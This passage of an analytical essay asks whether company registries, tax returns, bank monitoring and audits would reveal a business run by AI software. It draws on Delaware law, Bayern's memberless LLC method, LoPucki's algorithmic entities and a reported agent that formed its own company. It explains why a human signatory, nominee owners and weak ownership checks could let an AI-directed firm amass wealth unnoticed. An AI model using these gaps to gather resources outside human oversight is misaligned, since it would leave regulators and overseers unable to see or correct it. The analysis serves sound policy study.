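# Whether tax, disclosure and financial surveillance would reveal a business run by AI

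## What an AI-controlled business is and what the state records about companies

An AI-directed firm is a company in which software makes the business decisions, whether or not a person signs its papers. The software chooses what to sell, sets the prices, picks the suppliers and decides where the profits go, while the company, as a legal entity, owns the goods and the bank account. Small experiments exist. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that an AI agent (software that takes actions towards a goal) has chosen the goods and prices at a San Francisco shop since April 2026.

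Companies have to file papers regardless of who or what makes their decisions. A new company registers with a state office, reports its income on a tax return, and tells its bank who owns it. If it sells shares to the public, it must tell a securities regulator and an auditor much more. The people who designed these forms assumed that humans run companies, and it is not obvious that any of the forms would reveal that an AI runs one.

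Some people worry that an advanced AI system could gather wealth through lawful trade and then spend it on computing power, hired help and influence. Others answer that people would notice early, since a growing business leaves a trail of filings. The law professor Lynn LoPucki disagrees, arguing in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that software could use a legal entity as its identity, and so trade and accumulate wealth without anyone learning that it was software.

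Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in Delaware. In January 2026, Government Technology reported that Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought AI could raise money or buy companies but probably could not start a limited liability company, because the process has too many "human touches". But by July, Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay were arguing in Fortune (2026) that giving AI agents their own legal form would make their conduct "visible, traceable, and accountable", which suggests that the existing paperwork does not already do so.

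### Who decides, and who signs

Software can take part in running a company to very different degrees, and three cases need separating.

A firm is human-supervised if a person reviews its decisions and can change them, even if software drafts every order and proposes every price. The amount of automation therefore doesn't show whether a firm is human-supervised.

In an AI-directed firm with a signatory, software makes the decisions and a person signs the tax return and the bank's forms. The signatory has the legal power to refuse, but does not use it or does not look closely enough to know when to use it.

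In an AI-directed firm with no people, software makes the decisions and nobody has any role. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells a story that the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen published in 1986, before the technology existed, about the Personless Corporation, a widget maker that goes public and whose founders retire. LoPucki calls the modern version an "algorithmic entity". Under this strict definition, the algorithm makes the entity's decisions without human participation, and whoever wrote it can no longer modify it.

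Whether American law permits a company with no people is disputed. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that the last owner of a limited liability company can leave without the company dissolving, and that software can govern what remains. LoPucki doubts that reading of the statutes but accepts that a more roundabout arrangement achieves the same result. Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, treats such firms as hypothetical in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), a column in ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering specialists. But Knobel adds that "humanless companies" may already exist with nobody checking.

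The firm with a signatory is probably harder to identify from its records. Bayern thinks that one cooperating human makes little practical difference to how autonomous a firm is, even if that human keeps a formal right to change its rules. That seems right about control, but the human makes a very large difference to the paperwork, because each form that asks for a name and signature now has real ones.

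The line between supervising and merely signing is blurred, because many owners would fall somewhere between one who checks the software's work every morning and one who has never opened the file. A draft Delaware bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), defines an AI agent as software that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention". Because the definition specifies "routine" supervision, software that its owner checks once a quarter would presumably still count as an AI agent. The bill would let such an agent manage a new type of company, but Quinn notes that no legislator had introduced it as of November 2026.

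### The company law this needs

A legal entity is an organisation, such as a corporation, that can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Software is not a legal entity. LoPucki points out that the law regards an algorithm as property, which cannot own anything, so software can buy stock or rent a warehouse only through an entity.

The two common forms of American company are the corporation and the limited liability company, or LLC. Shareholders own a corporation and elect directors, who oversee the business and appoint officers such as the chief executive. An LLC has a looser structure, and its owners, called members, run it themselves unless they agree otherwise. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, the members who hold more than half of the interest in the profits control decisions by default, but the members can appoint a manager to run the company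 instead.

They do so in the operating agreement, the private contract that sets out how the LLC is governed. In Delaware, this agreement can be written, oral or implied by how the members behave. Each LLC also needs a registered agent, a person or firm with a Delaware address that accepts legal papers on its behalf. The LLC must give the agent the name, business address and telephone number of a natural person (a human being) to whom the agent can forward documents. The agent keeps those details, which do not go on the company's founding certificate.

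Delaware law requires the manager of an LLC to be a "person". The Delaware Code has a long list of what that word covers, including humans, corporations, trusts, committees and governments, but not software. An AI system that runs an ordinary Delaware LLC therefore holds no office in it, and a truthful form could not list it under any title.

The other is delegation, which allows a member or manager to pass any or all management powers to somebody else and still remain the member or manager. So long before anyone worried about AI, the person with the title didn't have to be the one making the decisions. On paper, a human manager who does whatever a program recommends is still the manager, and the program is a tool.

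An LLC's operating agreement is the document most likely to explain who makes the company's decisions, and it might describe the software's role. Bayern observes that an agreement can make rights or duties depend on a program's output, much as some firms already pay their owners by formulas that only software calculates. But most outsiders never see the agreement, and nothing in LLC law obliges a company to show it to, for example, someone selling it a house.

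### What the state and the bank hold

Four kinds of record could matter.

- Company registry: the people who form a company, or an agent acting for them, file its founding papers with a state office, where creditors, lawyers, police and any member of the public can read them.
- Tax: the company or its owner files returns with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, and often with a state as well, and tax officials read them but must keep them from the public.
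- Bank monitoring: the bank builds a file from the customer's identity papers and payments, and sends the US Treasury confidential suspicious-activity reports, which neither the public nor the customer may see.
- Securities filings and audit: a listed company files regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, including accounts that an outside auditor has examined, and investors and everyone else can read them online.

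A business that forms and operates in Delaware deals with several agencies, which ask for different information, and none of them sees the whole company. According to the Delaware Division of Corporations, its own office handles the annual franchise tax or report, the state's Division of Revenue handles the tax on gross receipts, and the IRS handles federal income tax.

A state registry can hold very little information about a company. To form a Delaware LLC, someone signs a certificate of formation. The Delaware Code requires the certificate to give only the company's name and the name and address of its registered agent and office, though the members may add more. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law article on telling AI agents apart, cites another statute with an equally short list. The signer affirms, under penalty of perjury, that the facts on the certificate are true to the best of the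 signer's knowledge, but the certificate has no line for who manages the company or how.

The state learns little more about a company over time. Delaware LLCs pay a yearly tax but file no annual report. Corporations file one, and the Delaware Division of Corporations requires it to name all the directors, but not the shareholders or every officer.

Some records name people, such as the registered agent, a director or the person who opened the firm's account. Investigators can question these people, but being named in a record does not establish that a person decides anything. Other records show what the firm bought and sold, whom it paid and when, and what profit it made. These can point to AI control only if software and people run a business in recognisably different ways.

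The most direct evidence of whether AI runs a business would be records of how the firm makes decisions, such as a log of who approved a purchase or a message in which the owner overrules the software. Outsiders are least likely to hold this kind of evidence, because a small private company keeps it in its own files and has no general duty to send it to anyone. The closest equivalent in a public filing is probably a listed company's report on its internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate.

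### Two retailers

Two hypothetical online retailers provide a test for each record. Both are LLCs with $3 million in yearly sales, no employees and one human signatory, who is also the sole member. They sell the same kitchenware, use the same software and bank at the same branch. In one, the signatory reviews the software's decisions and can change them, while in the other the signatory signs what the software produces without reviewing it. A record can reveal AI control only if it differs between the two companies.

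Reviewing here means that the supervising signatory looks at prices, suppliers, advertising budgets and contracts, and sometimes says no. It doesn't include checking every sale. If the average order is 60 dollars, each firm handles 50,000 orders a year, or about 137 a day, and no sensible owner of either firm would check them one by one.

The comparison uses closely matched firms because a looser one would overstate how well records reveal AI control. The AI-directed retailer's records would differ from those of a shop with twenty staff because only the shop has a payroll. But the human-supervised retailer has no payroll either. A missing payroll indicates only that a business has no employees, and many people run businesses alone.

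The certificate of formation, for example, fails the test because the two retailers' certificates differ only in names and addresses. State tax filings don't seem to distinguish the retailers either. The Delaware Division of Revenue treats a single-member LLC as a "disregarded entity" unless it chooses to be taxed as a corporation, so the company files no state income tax return of its own. The member reports its profit on Schedule C, an attachment to a personal return. Both signatories fill in the same schedule, and neither has to say who set the prices.

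The same rule holds when a record gives only a hint. An investigator divides the probability of the record if the firm is AI-directed by its probability if a person supervises, then multiplies the starting odds that the firm is AI-directed by this ratio to get the new odds. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one such retailer in a hundred is AI-directed, so the odds are 1 to 99. If 5% of both kinds of firm set off a bank alert, the ratio is 1 and the alert leaves the odds unchanged, however suspicious it looks. If 10% of AI-directed firms and 5% of supervised ones set it off, the ratio is 2 and the odds become 2 to 99. An investigator who concluded that a firm with an alert was AI-directed would still be wrong about 98 times in 100.

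The two firms' records could also differ indirectly. The supervising signatory might stop a foolish bulk order that the other signatory lets through, and the mistake would then show up in the other firm's payments and its profit for the year. How much this helps to distinguish the firms depends on how often the reviewer changes a decision. If the reviewer changes one in fifty, only that decision and its consequences would distinguish them, and better software would leave the reviewer less to correct.

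The test is deliberately hard, and it leaves out the firm with no people. A form that requires a living person's name might well expose that firm, which would have to leave the space blank or give a false identity, and still be useless for telling the two retailers apart. How reassuring such a form is depends largely on how hard it is for an AI-directed firm to find one person willing to sign.

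## The view that filings and gatekeepers would expose an AI-run firm

People who think an AI-directed firm would be discovered doubt that it could easily find someone to sign for it, and doubt even more that this person would keep quiet. A company has to pass a series of checkpoints, and at each one it can't proceed until an outsider accepts its papers. For the kitchenware retailer, these might be the state registry, the registered agent, the IRS when it issues a tax number, the bank, the card payment processor, and the IRS again when the first return is due. At most of them, someone expects to deal with an identifiable person.

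The human director of an AI-run firm takes on some risk. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Australian, British and Delaware law for the rule that directors must take reasonable steps to inform themselves about the company and keep systems that bring serious risks to the board. It adds that harm from AI agents used by staff without approval still counts as something a director ought to have known about. So a director who lets a program run the business unwatched cannot plead ignorance. This gives directors a reason to ask questions, and they might refuse to sign or might tell someone about the arrangement.

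An AI-run firm would find it harder to avoid detection as it grew. It would have to deal with a landlord to rent a warehouse and a lender to get a large loan, and outside shareholders may want an auditor. Since the firms that worry people most are the ones that get rich, they would also face the most checks.

### Who holds the view

Most people who hold this view defend only part of it. The closest to an official version is a remark by Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, that "human touches" would probably keep an AI from starting an LLC there. The remark concerns only forming a company, and software can take over a company the day after a person forms it. According to GovTech's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*, Patibanda-Sanchez also asked the state's AI commission whether Delaware should let AI form companies, and said officials had "way more questions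 than any kind of answer".

By July 2026 the emphasis had changed. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) recall Nay's argument from three years earlier that the law of several states does not clearly stop an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. They also think attempts to prohibit this are unlikely to succeed. The two positions are compatible if a person is needed only to start a company.

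A software project has since challenged even the narrow claim, though in Ohio. In May 2026 ClawBank, which builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company called Aineko LLC without direct instruction. JBizNews reports that the agent also obtained a tax number from the IRS, and Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes posts in Manfred's name that mention a federally insured bank account. By ClawBank's account, Manfred dealt with the registry, the tax authority and a bank, and none of them stopped it. The public learned that Manfred was software because its makers said so. But a human was easy to find, since the developer, Justice Conder, was speaking to the press.

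Writers who are sceptical of AI takeover tend to make a broader argument. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that existing controls on important decisions, including financial controls, provide several layers of protection against a catastrophe from AI that acts against its users' intent. They expect people to stay in charge mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and they want regulation to help. They are writing about catastrophe, not company filings, so these controls would expose an AI-directed firm only if one of them involved checking who makes its decisions. The signatory of the AI-directed retailer is a rubber stamp, a problem Narayanan and Kapoor recognise. They think that if a human must approve every action, usually either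 the human becomes a rubber stamp or the firm loses out to a less careful rival.

Michael Borella (2026), writing on the patent-law blog Patent Docs, argues that generative AI is probabilistic, which limits its use in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, and that such tasks need humans. If so, AI-directed firms would be rare in high-stakes industries, though not necessarily in low-stakes ones such as selling kitchenware. But this is no reason to think that the AI-directed firms that do exist would be visible.

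Kelley (2026) finds in *Codifying Command* that statutes currently limit AI on corporate boards to non-voting functions, so a corporation's directors must be human. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a blockchain-based system in which AI agents could trade, similarly argues that even an agent acting through a shell company or a trust still depends on human directors or beneficiaries. It treats this dependence as an obstacle to agents' independence from people.

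The best-developed case concerns money. Peter Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, argues in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the bank's staff blog, that finance is a natural place to control AI. A few banks, card networks and exchanges carry most payments, and they can see a transaction and block it. An AI system without access to them could not operate at a meaningful scale. Cryptocurrency wouldn't remove the need for access, because most suppliers and workers still want ordinary money and someone has to convert it. Denton thinks imperfect enforcement would be enough if it added sufficient friction. But he is proposing new controls, including compulsory registration of the digital wallets that AI agents control. Such a register would be of little use if payment firms could already identify those wallets.

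Outside these professions, many people expect AI to remain a tool because governments will regulate it and, if necessary, forbid it by law to found or run companies. The standard reply is that a person could sign every form while software made the decisions, so a government could enforce such a law against the people named on the forms and still miss the software. The same objection applies to the checkpoints, and some arithmetic gives an idea of how much it weakens them.

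### Six checkpoints, or one

Suppose there are six checkpoints, each of which would catch 30% of AI-directed firms if it examined them all. The numbers are invented, and 30% is deliberately modest. If the checkpoints are independent, 70% of the firms get past the first, 49% get past the second, and about 12% (0.7 to the sixth power) get past all six. Together, six weak checks would catch 88% of AI-directed firms, and ten would catch 97%.

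This result depends heavily on the checks being independent, meaning that passing the registry's check doesn't change a firm's chance of passing the bank's. That would be reasonable if the registry and the bank were looking for different things. But if both mainly want a real person with valid papers who will sign, a firm that has such a person can satisfy both. Passing the early checks also makes the later ones easier, because a bank will usually want to see the founding certificate and the tax number before it opens a business account.

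Suppose instead that 70% of AI-directed firms have a willing human, and that every checkpoint stops all the firms without one and no others. Each checkpoint alone still catches 30% of firms, but it is the same 30% each time, so the five checkpoints after the first stop no additional firms. The share that passes all six is 70%, almost six times as high as before.

A less extreme case gives much the same result. Suppose half the firms have a willing human signatory and pass every checkpoint, while each checkpoint catches 60% of the other half, so the average is again 30%. After six checkpoints, almost all the firms without a signatory have been caught and all the firms with one remain.

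| Assumption | Caught by any one checkpoint | Pass six | Pass ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints are independent | 30% | 12% | 3% |
| Half the firms have a willing human | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% of the firms have a willing human | 30% | 70% | 70% |

In the last two rows, adding more checkpoints of the same kind makes practically no difference. The outcome depends on how many AI-directed firms have a willing human, and nobody knows that number. It could be high, because such a firm need not recruit anyone. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a world where all but two small countries still require a human board of directors, and several places still require human officers, but the people in those posts increasingly leave much or all of the work to AI. A firm that gradually came to be run by AI would already have a human signatory, probably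 the founder, with years of genuine filings.

Defenders of the checkpoint view can answer that a person who is willing to sign for the firm may later refuse. If the signatory has a 5% chance of backing out at each signature, about 26% of these firms would lose their signatory within six signatures, and about 71% within 24. This is a fair point, but the chance would probably fall over time, because someone who has signed twenty times without trouble has less reason to hesitate at the next signature.

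The penalty for perjury on Delaware's certificate of formation also does little to deter a signatory, who can complete the form truthfully while software runs everything. A director's duty to stay informed seems a better deterrent, but it mostly protects the company and its other owners. In the AI-directed retailer, the signatory is the only owner, so there is no other owner to complain.

Growth still supports the checkpoint view if the new checkpoints examine something new. A lender who asks the owner to explain last year's pricing is testing whether the owner knows the business, which a valid passport does not show. The original arithmetic would then be partly right. The number of such checks a private company faces, and the size at which it faces them, therefore matter more than the total number of forms.

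### Being recognised and being findable

The claim that filings would "expose" an AI-directed firm has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that an outsider would recognise that software was making the decisions. The weak version is only that an outsider could find a human to hold accountable. Manfred's company fits the weak version well, since Conder was easy to find, but it gives little support to the strong one, because an announcement, not a filing, revealed the software.

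People who work on identity checks give the strong claim little support. Nejc Korosec, head of compliance at the firm Moneyhub, says that a bank's checks on its customers work because "we know a human is at the source", and that AI agents disrupt this. The consulting firm Crowe similarly argues in *Crypto Asset Wallet Due Diligence in the Era of AI* that the usual checks establish which person or legal entity the customer is, while AI blurs the line between that customer and whatever starts a given transaction. Zor Gorelov, in *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, wants new rules so that banks can verify AI agents. All three mostly describe agents that act for a known customer, as in the case of the AI-directed retailer with its human signatory.

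For the strong claim to hold, at least one record must differ between the AI-directed retailer and the human-supervised one. Someone must also read that record and be able to tell AI direction from ordinary automation without accusing many innocent firms. Failing that, the signatory must understand the arrangement and tell someone.

The weak claim has better support. International standards define a company's beneficial owner as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it, and the Bank for International Settlements uses this definition in its guidance on how banks should manage money-laundering risk. Andres Knobel argues in ACAMS Today that even if AI creates and controls a company, there should be a human who ultimately benefits. But Knobel describes a possible exception, in which an AI agent with a narrow task, such as designing a shoe, decides for itself to start selling the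 product. A human is still involved, but very remotely.

Even the weak claim has critics. Blycha and colleagues argue that current technical standards can establish that an AI agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports that Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind Delaware's draft law on AI-run companies, told a meeting that no party is clearly responsible when transactions by AI agents go wrong. Both criticisms concern agents in general, including ones that act across several organisations. A registered company with one named owner should be an easier case.

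Filings and gatekeepers make an AI-run firm easier to expose only if some checkpoint requires the firm to name a natural person, and somebody verifies that the person exists and keeps the name up to date. That person must also be able to stop the software, hand over its records or pay compensation. An investigator may learn nothing from questioning a nominee who has never seen the accounts.

The two claims also matter at different times. A findable human is most useful after something has gone wrong, when a customer sues or a tax payment goes missing, and a court can freeze the company's account without knowing whether software ran it. But a firm that pays its taxes and suppliers on time gives nobody a reason to look up its owner. An AI system might therefore grow rich through lawful trade without being noticed, even if the weak claim were true of every company in Delaware. A limit on what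 AI agents may spend, which Denton also suggests, would work only if the strong claim were true, because a bank can't apply the limit without knowing which accounts AI agents control.

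## The view that it would pass as an ordinary automated company

The opposite view is that an AI-directed firm would look like any other company that relies heavily on software, so its filings would give nobody a reason to ask who makes the decisions. The main defenders of this view are law professors, who argue from company law rather than from a forecast about AI. If an LLC's operating agreement can hand decisions to software, they argue, the software can use the company's rights without having any of its own.

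People who accept this view disagree about whether it matters. LoPucki thinks such companies may threaten human survival, while *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes them as a modest extension of what business law already allows.

### A company with no members

The idea dates from 2014, when Bayern's *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* pointed out that Bitcoin lets software do business without the traditional financial system and suggested that an LLC with no members would suit such software. Bayern later set out the method in four steps.

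1. A founder files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular software system determines.
3. The founder transfers the system's hardware, and any intellectual property in it, to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The LLC is still the legal person afterwards, and it owns the software that directs it. The authorities can regulate, sue or dissolve the company like any other. The software doesn't have to be very clever, since one of Bayern's examples is a program that brokers cloud storage. But it would need some way to hire a lawyer, because a company that doesn't answer a lawsuit can lose by default.

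Presumably few founders would want to do this, because they would give up the profits along with the control. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, gives the example of a wealthy donor who wants an archive of the internet to last for ever and doesn't trust future trustees to maintain it. LoPucki adds other motives, including curiosity, terrorism and a wish to avoid liability for what the software does. These motives are all plausible but unusual.

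The legal dispute is mainly about the fourth step, because a company normally dissolves once it has no owners. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute behind the LLC laws of more than twenty states, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. But this is only a default, and an operating agreement can change it. As Bayern notes, New York allows 180 days or whatever other period the operating agreement provides. Virginia sets no default limit. Bayern concludes that a founder could write an agreement that lets the company continue indefinitely without members.

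The chief critic is Scherer (2018), who argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* that the courts would not allow it. In the passages Bayern quotes, Scherer relies heavily on definitions. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so on Scherer's reading a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. Scherer also argues that the statutes' many references to members and managers show that legislators expected people to be in charge, and that judges would reject any other result as absurd.

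Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute expressly provides for a period without members. The uniform act lists the dissolution rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day limit is not on the list. Even a company that has to dissolve can take years to wind up its affairs, and it can sue and hold property in the meantime.

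Bayern seems right that an LLC can exist for a while without members, but it is less clear that it can do so indefinitely. One of Bayern's footnotes describes the New York and uniform-act periods as time limits for appointing a new member. This suggests that legislators wanted to give a company without members time to find one, and a judge might well refuse to let it go without members permanently.

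But a judge would have to hear a case first. Bayern imagines a robot that buys a house for $350,000 through an LLC. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot owns it and go to court. Bayern asks what law the sale broke, and whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money too. These are good questions, but the example doesn't explain how the neighbours found out, which is the harder part. Elsewhere in the essay, Bayern says an outsider would have to discover the arrangement and then prove it.

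The fourth step may not be necessary. Two LLCs could each be the other's only member, so that both have an owner that isn't human. LoPucki accepts this roundabout arrangement. Alternatively, a company could keep its human members but have an agreement that makes it practically impossible for them to overrule the software, for example by requiring 990 out of 1,000 to agree. Only one state has to permit any of this, because American courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs.

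Other countries have stricter laws. Bayern and colleagues report that most scholars in Germany think a limited company can go without members only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One objection to memberless companies is that they have no working body to make decisions, but the article suggests that this objection is much weaker if software can make them.

### LoPucki's case that governments could not tell

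LoPucki concludes that governments probably could not prevent or control companies like Bayern's, because of four features of company law.

Software can lawfully have sole control of most kinds of company in most countries. American corporations look like an exception, and *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* takes it as settled that their managers must be natural persons. LoPucki tested this in 2016 by forming BA 230 Corporation in Delaware with a certificate that gave it no board of directors and made an LLC its manager. He relied on a clause in the statute that lets a certificate depart from the usual requirement of a board. Delaware accepted the certificate and later an annual report that named no director, and in August 2017 the state's website still showed the company in good standing. This suggests that the registry was not checking for human directors, but it doesn't prove that a board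 is optional, because a registry's acceptance is not a court ruling.

Companies can also change the law that governs them without moving their operations, for instance by merging into a foreign company. In LoPucki's survey of eight jurisdictions, only China and Japan placed meaningful limits on this.

What matters most for detection is that governments, particularly in the United States, don't know who controls the companies they register. A Delaware corporation has to identify an incorporator, a registered agent and a contact person, but none of them needs to know who controls it. Firms that set up companies for clients may not know either. LoPucki cites a study in which J. C. Sharman and colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 of these firms in 181 countries. Almost half did not ask for proper identification, and 22% required no identity documents.

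Finally, governments earn money by registering companies, so they compete for the business and avoid intrusive questions. Delaware got more than a quarter of its revenue this way in the mid-2000s. If one state required companies to name whoever makes their decisions, founders could register elsewhere and still trade in that state.

LoPucki thinks a company gives software a safer identity than a false human name. Pretending to be human would take fraud, which someone might uncover at any time, and business partners would expect to meet the same person again. Software that uses a company doesn't need to lie, and anyone can form one quickly and cheaply. Other businesses deal with companies every day, and nobody finds it odd when a company sends a different representative to each meeting. LoPucki thinks that such a company, once running, might be "virtually indistinguishable" from one that humans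 control.

Some of this depends on American law as it stood in 2018. Congress was then considering a bill requiring companies to report their beneficial owners, and LoPucki cited an estimate that gave an earlier version a 1% chance of passing. Despite his pessimism, Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting, which left an ordinary Delaware LLC in roughly the position LoPucki had described. The claim was always weaker in the European Union, whose members had already begun to require this kind of disclosure.

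The point about competition between states has held up better. Reyes found in 2021 that several states had recently changed their business law to accommodate companies that run entirely on computer code, and Delaware's draft bill on AI-run companies fits the same pattern. The argument about identity hardly depends on the law as it stood in 2018, and should hold wherever companies trade through representatives and nobody asks who instructs them.

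Still, LoPucki's evidence is narrower than the conclusion. The article's discussion of detection is about the documents people file to form a company. Tax returns, payment records and audits might reveal more, and each needs to be tested separately.

LoPucki also thinks that the best way to detect software-controlled companies would be to make every company disclose its beneficial owners. A company with no people would then have to admit that software controls it or falsely name a human, whom investigators could question. LoPucki cites research showing that front men in criminal cases usually confess when the police confront them. But disclosure would not expose the AI-directed retailer, because its signatory can truthfully claim to own the whole company.

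### When no human fits the definition

Andres Knobel warns in ACAMS Today that AI may make the idea of beneficial ownership "increasingly obsolete". Knobel's earlier piece for the Tax Justice Network, *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* (2025), explains that if AI really controls a company, no human meets the control part of the standard definition.

Knobel's argument doesn't apply to every automated company. If a founder programs a company to buy gold below one price and sell it above another, the founder still controls it through those instructions. But AI can make decisions that even its developers cannot predict or control. A founder with no technical background who paid for such a service would have no real influence over the company. The law could still count this founder as the beneficial owner based on ownership alone. That test would not work if someone merely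 asked an AI to make money and the AI set up a company by itself, because this person might not own the company either.

Knobel proposes extending the definition to anyone who benefits from the company. Colombia already does something like this by counting the right to receive dividends. Registers might then have to collect information about a company's assets, bank accounts and payments as well as its owner's passport. In the later column, Knobel adds that every company should have at least one human who is liable for it and who is verified when the company forms and whenever its ownership changes.

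The existing definition works for the two kitchenware retailers, though. Each signatory is the beneficial owner, so a register would hold the same kind of accurate entry for both. Adding benefit to the definition would not change this, because each signatory receives all of the profit. Knobel has identified a real gap, but it mainly affects companies with no human owner or only a very remote connection to any human.

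### Judging the company by what it does

Some people accept that an AI-directed firm could pass as an ordinary one but are not alarmed, because they think the law should judge what a company does, regardless of who or what made the decision. Bayern doubts that anyone could draw a clear line between an autonomous company and a nearly autonomous one, and suggests that conventional businesses may be "a quaint form of artificial intelligence". Many decisions in a large corporation result from procedures involving dozens of people, and no single person can be said to have made them. The law deals with this by treating the corporation itself as the actor. It can dissolve the corporation or make it pay compensation, and it could do the same to a company run by software.

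Holding a company liable is harder when an offence requires intent. American courts usually attribute an employee's intent to the corporation, so a company that replaced the employee with software might escape liability. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, has proposed two ways to close this gap. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) argues that courts should treat a company's algorithms as part of the company's mind. *Employed Algorithms* (2023) compares software to staff, and would make a company liable for what an algorithm does if the company controls and benefits from it. Both proposals fit the more general principle, described by Alexander, Simon and Pinard in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), that the law normally traces an object's effects back to some legal subject.

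California's AB 316 enacts part of this approach. Since January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain, such as that the harm was not foreseeable. A bill in Ohio has a similar aim. Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) sums this up as outlawing the defence "it wasn't me, the AI did it".

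Suppose the AI-directed retailer sells a pan whose handle comes off, burning a customer in California. The customer can sue the LLC, and the LLC can't avoid paying by blaming the software that chose the supplier. This probably makes the lawsuit less likely to reveal the software's role, because the retailer has less to gain by mentioning it and the customer may not need to prove who or what chose the supplier.

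LoPucki worries mainly that threats don't work on companies with no people. Prison and disgrace don't deter software, as they might a human controller, and it risks only the resources it spends. If a court shuts one company down, a copy of the software may still be running another. The worry applies less to the AI-directed retailer, because its signatory can go to prison, but that threat restrains the software only if the signatory is paying attention.

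A more basic limit of judging a company by its conduct is that it works only if the company does something wrong and somebody notices. It would miss an AI system that grew rich through lawful trade. People who favour this approach may reply that such a company does no harm. That is a reason not to mind if the company goes unrecognised, but it doesn't address worries about what the software will eventually do with the money.

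### Why bans on AI personhood miss these companies

State legislators have mostly worried that a government might recognise AI itself as a person. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws declaring that AI cannot have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Both chambers in Tennessee passed a bill in April that excludes AI from the state's legal definition of a "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

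The Idaho and Utah measures prevent government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The same article quotes Cody Maynard, the Oklahoma representative behind his state's bill, as saying that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would".

A company can own software just as it can own a hammer. The legal person in the AI-directed retailer's case is the LLC, and nobody has asked the state to give the software any legal status. A Utah official who accepted the retailer's papers would be recognising a company with a human owner, which the state's ban on AI personhood does not forbid. Bayern's memberless LLC doesn't depend on AI personhood either, since it is meant to give software the practical abilities of a legal person without any new recognition. *Legal personhood corporate ownership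 and formation*, a forum post about companies in which holders of digital tokens vote, calls a similar arrangement "legal personality by proxy".

The bans could still affect the dispute between Bayern and Scherer. A judge in Idaho who wanted to reject a memberless company could now cite a statute as evidence that the legislature opposes giving software its own legal standing, though the ruling would have little effect on a company formed in a more permissive state. In 2019 Bayern could argue that American business law was moving towards giving software more authority, but that is now only partly true.

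Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* may reach further than the other bills. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and prohibit them from obtaining legal personhood. *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws* reports that it would also deny them legal rights as spouses, managers or property owners. This could stop an Ohio company from openly appointing software as its manager, but it would not affect the AI-directed retailer, where a human holds the title of manager. To cover the retailer, a law would have to regulate who makes the decisions in practice, and Ohio would need evidence that the signatory never reviews them to enforce it.

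## Whether a named human must appear, and what the name proves

A Delaware corporation's directors must be human, but a Delaware LLC doesn't need a human manager. Differences like this determine what a firm with no people could do, though they matter much less to a firm that has a person willing to sign for it.

### Directors and managers

Section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation law requires a board of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". California and Nevada have the same requirement, according to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*, and Nevada's directors must also be at least 18. Neither software nor another company can sit on the board in these states.

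Every director has to be human, but Section 141(a) makes it less clear that every corporation has to have directors. It puts the board in charge of the corporation unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, and a certificate that uses this exception can give the board's powers to some other "person or persons". The word "natural" doesn't appear there. LoPucki relied on this clause to form BA 230 Corporation with an LLC as its manager.

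In the Hastings Law Journal, Daeenabi argues that many of the reasons for the requirement that directors be human are historical, that nobody has properly examined it in light of AI, and that corporations should be allowed to appoint AI directors. Delaware corporations already have to list their directors in an annual report, so a corporation that appointed an AI director would have to disclose it to the state. But a corporation that didn't want to disclose its use of AI could keep a human board.

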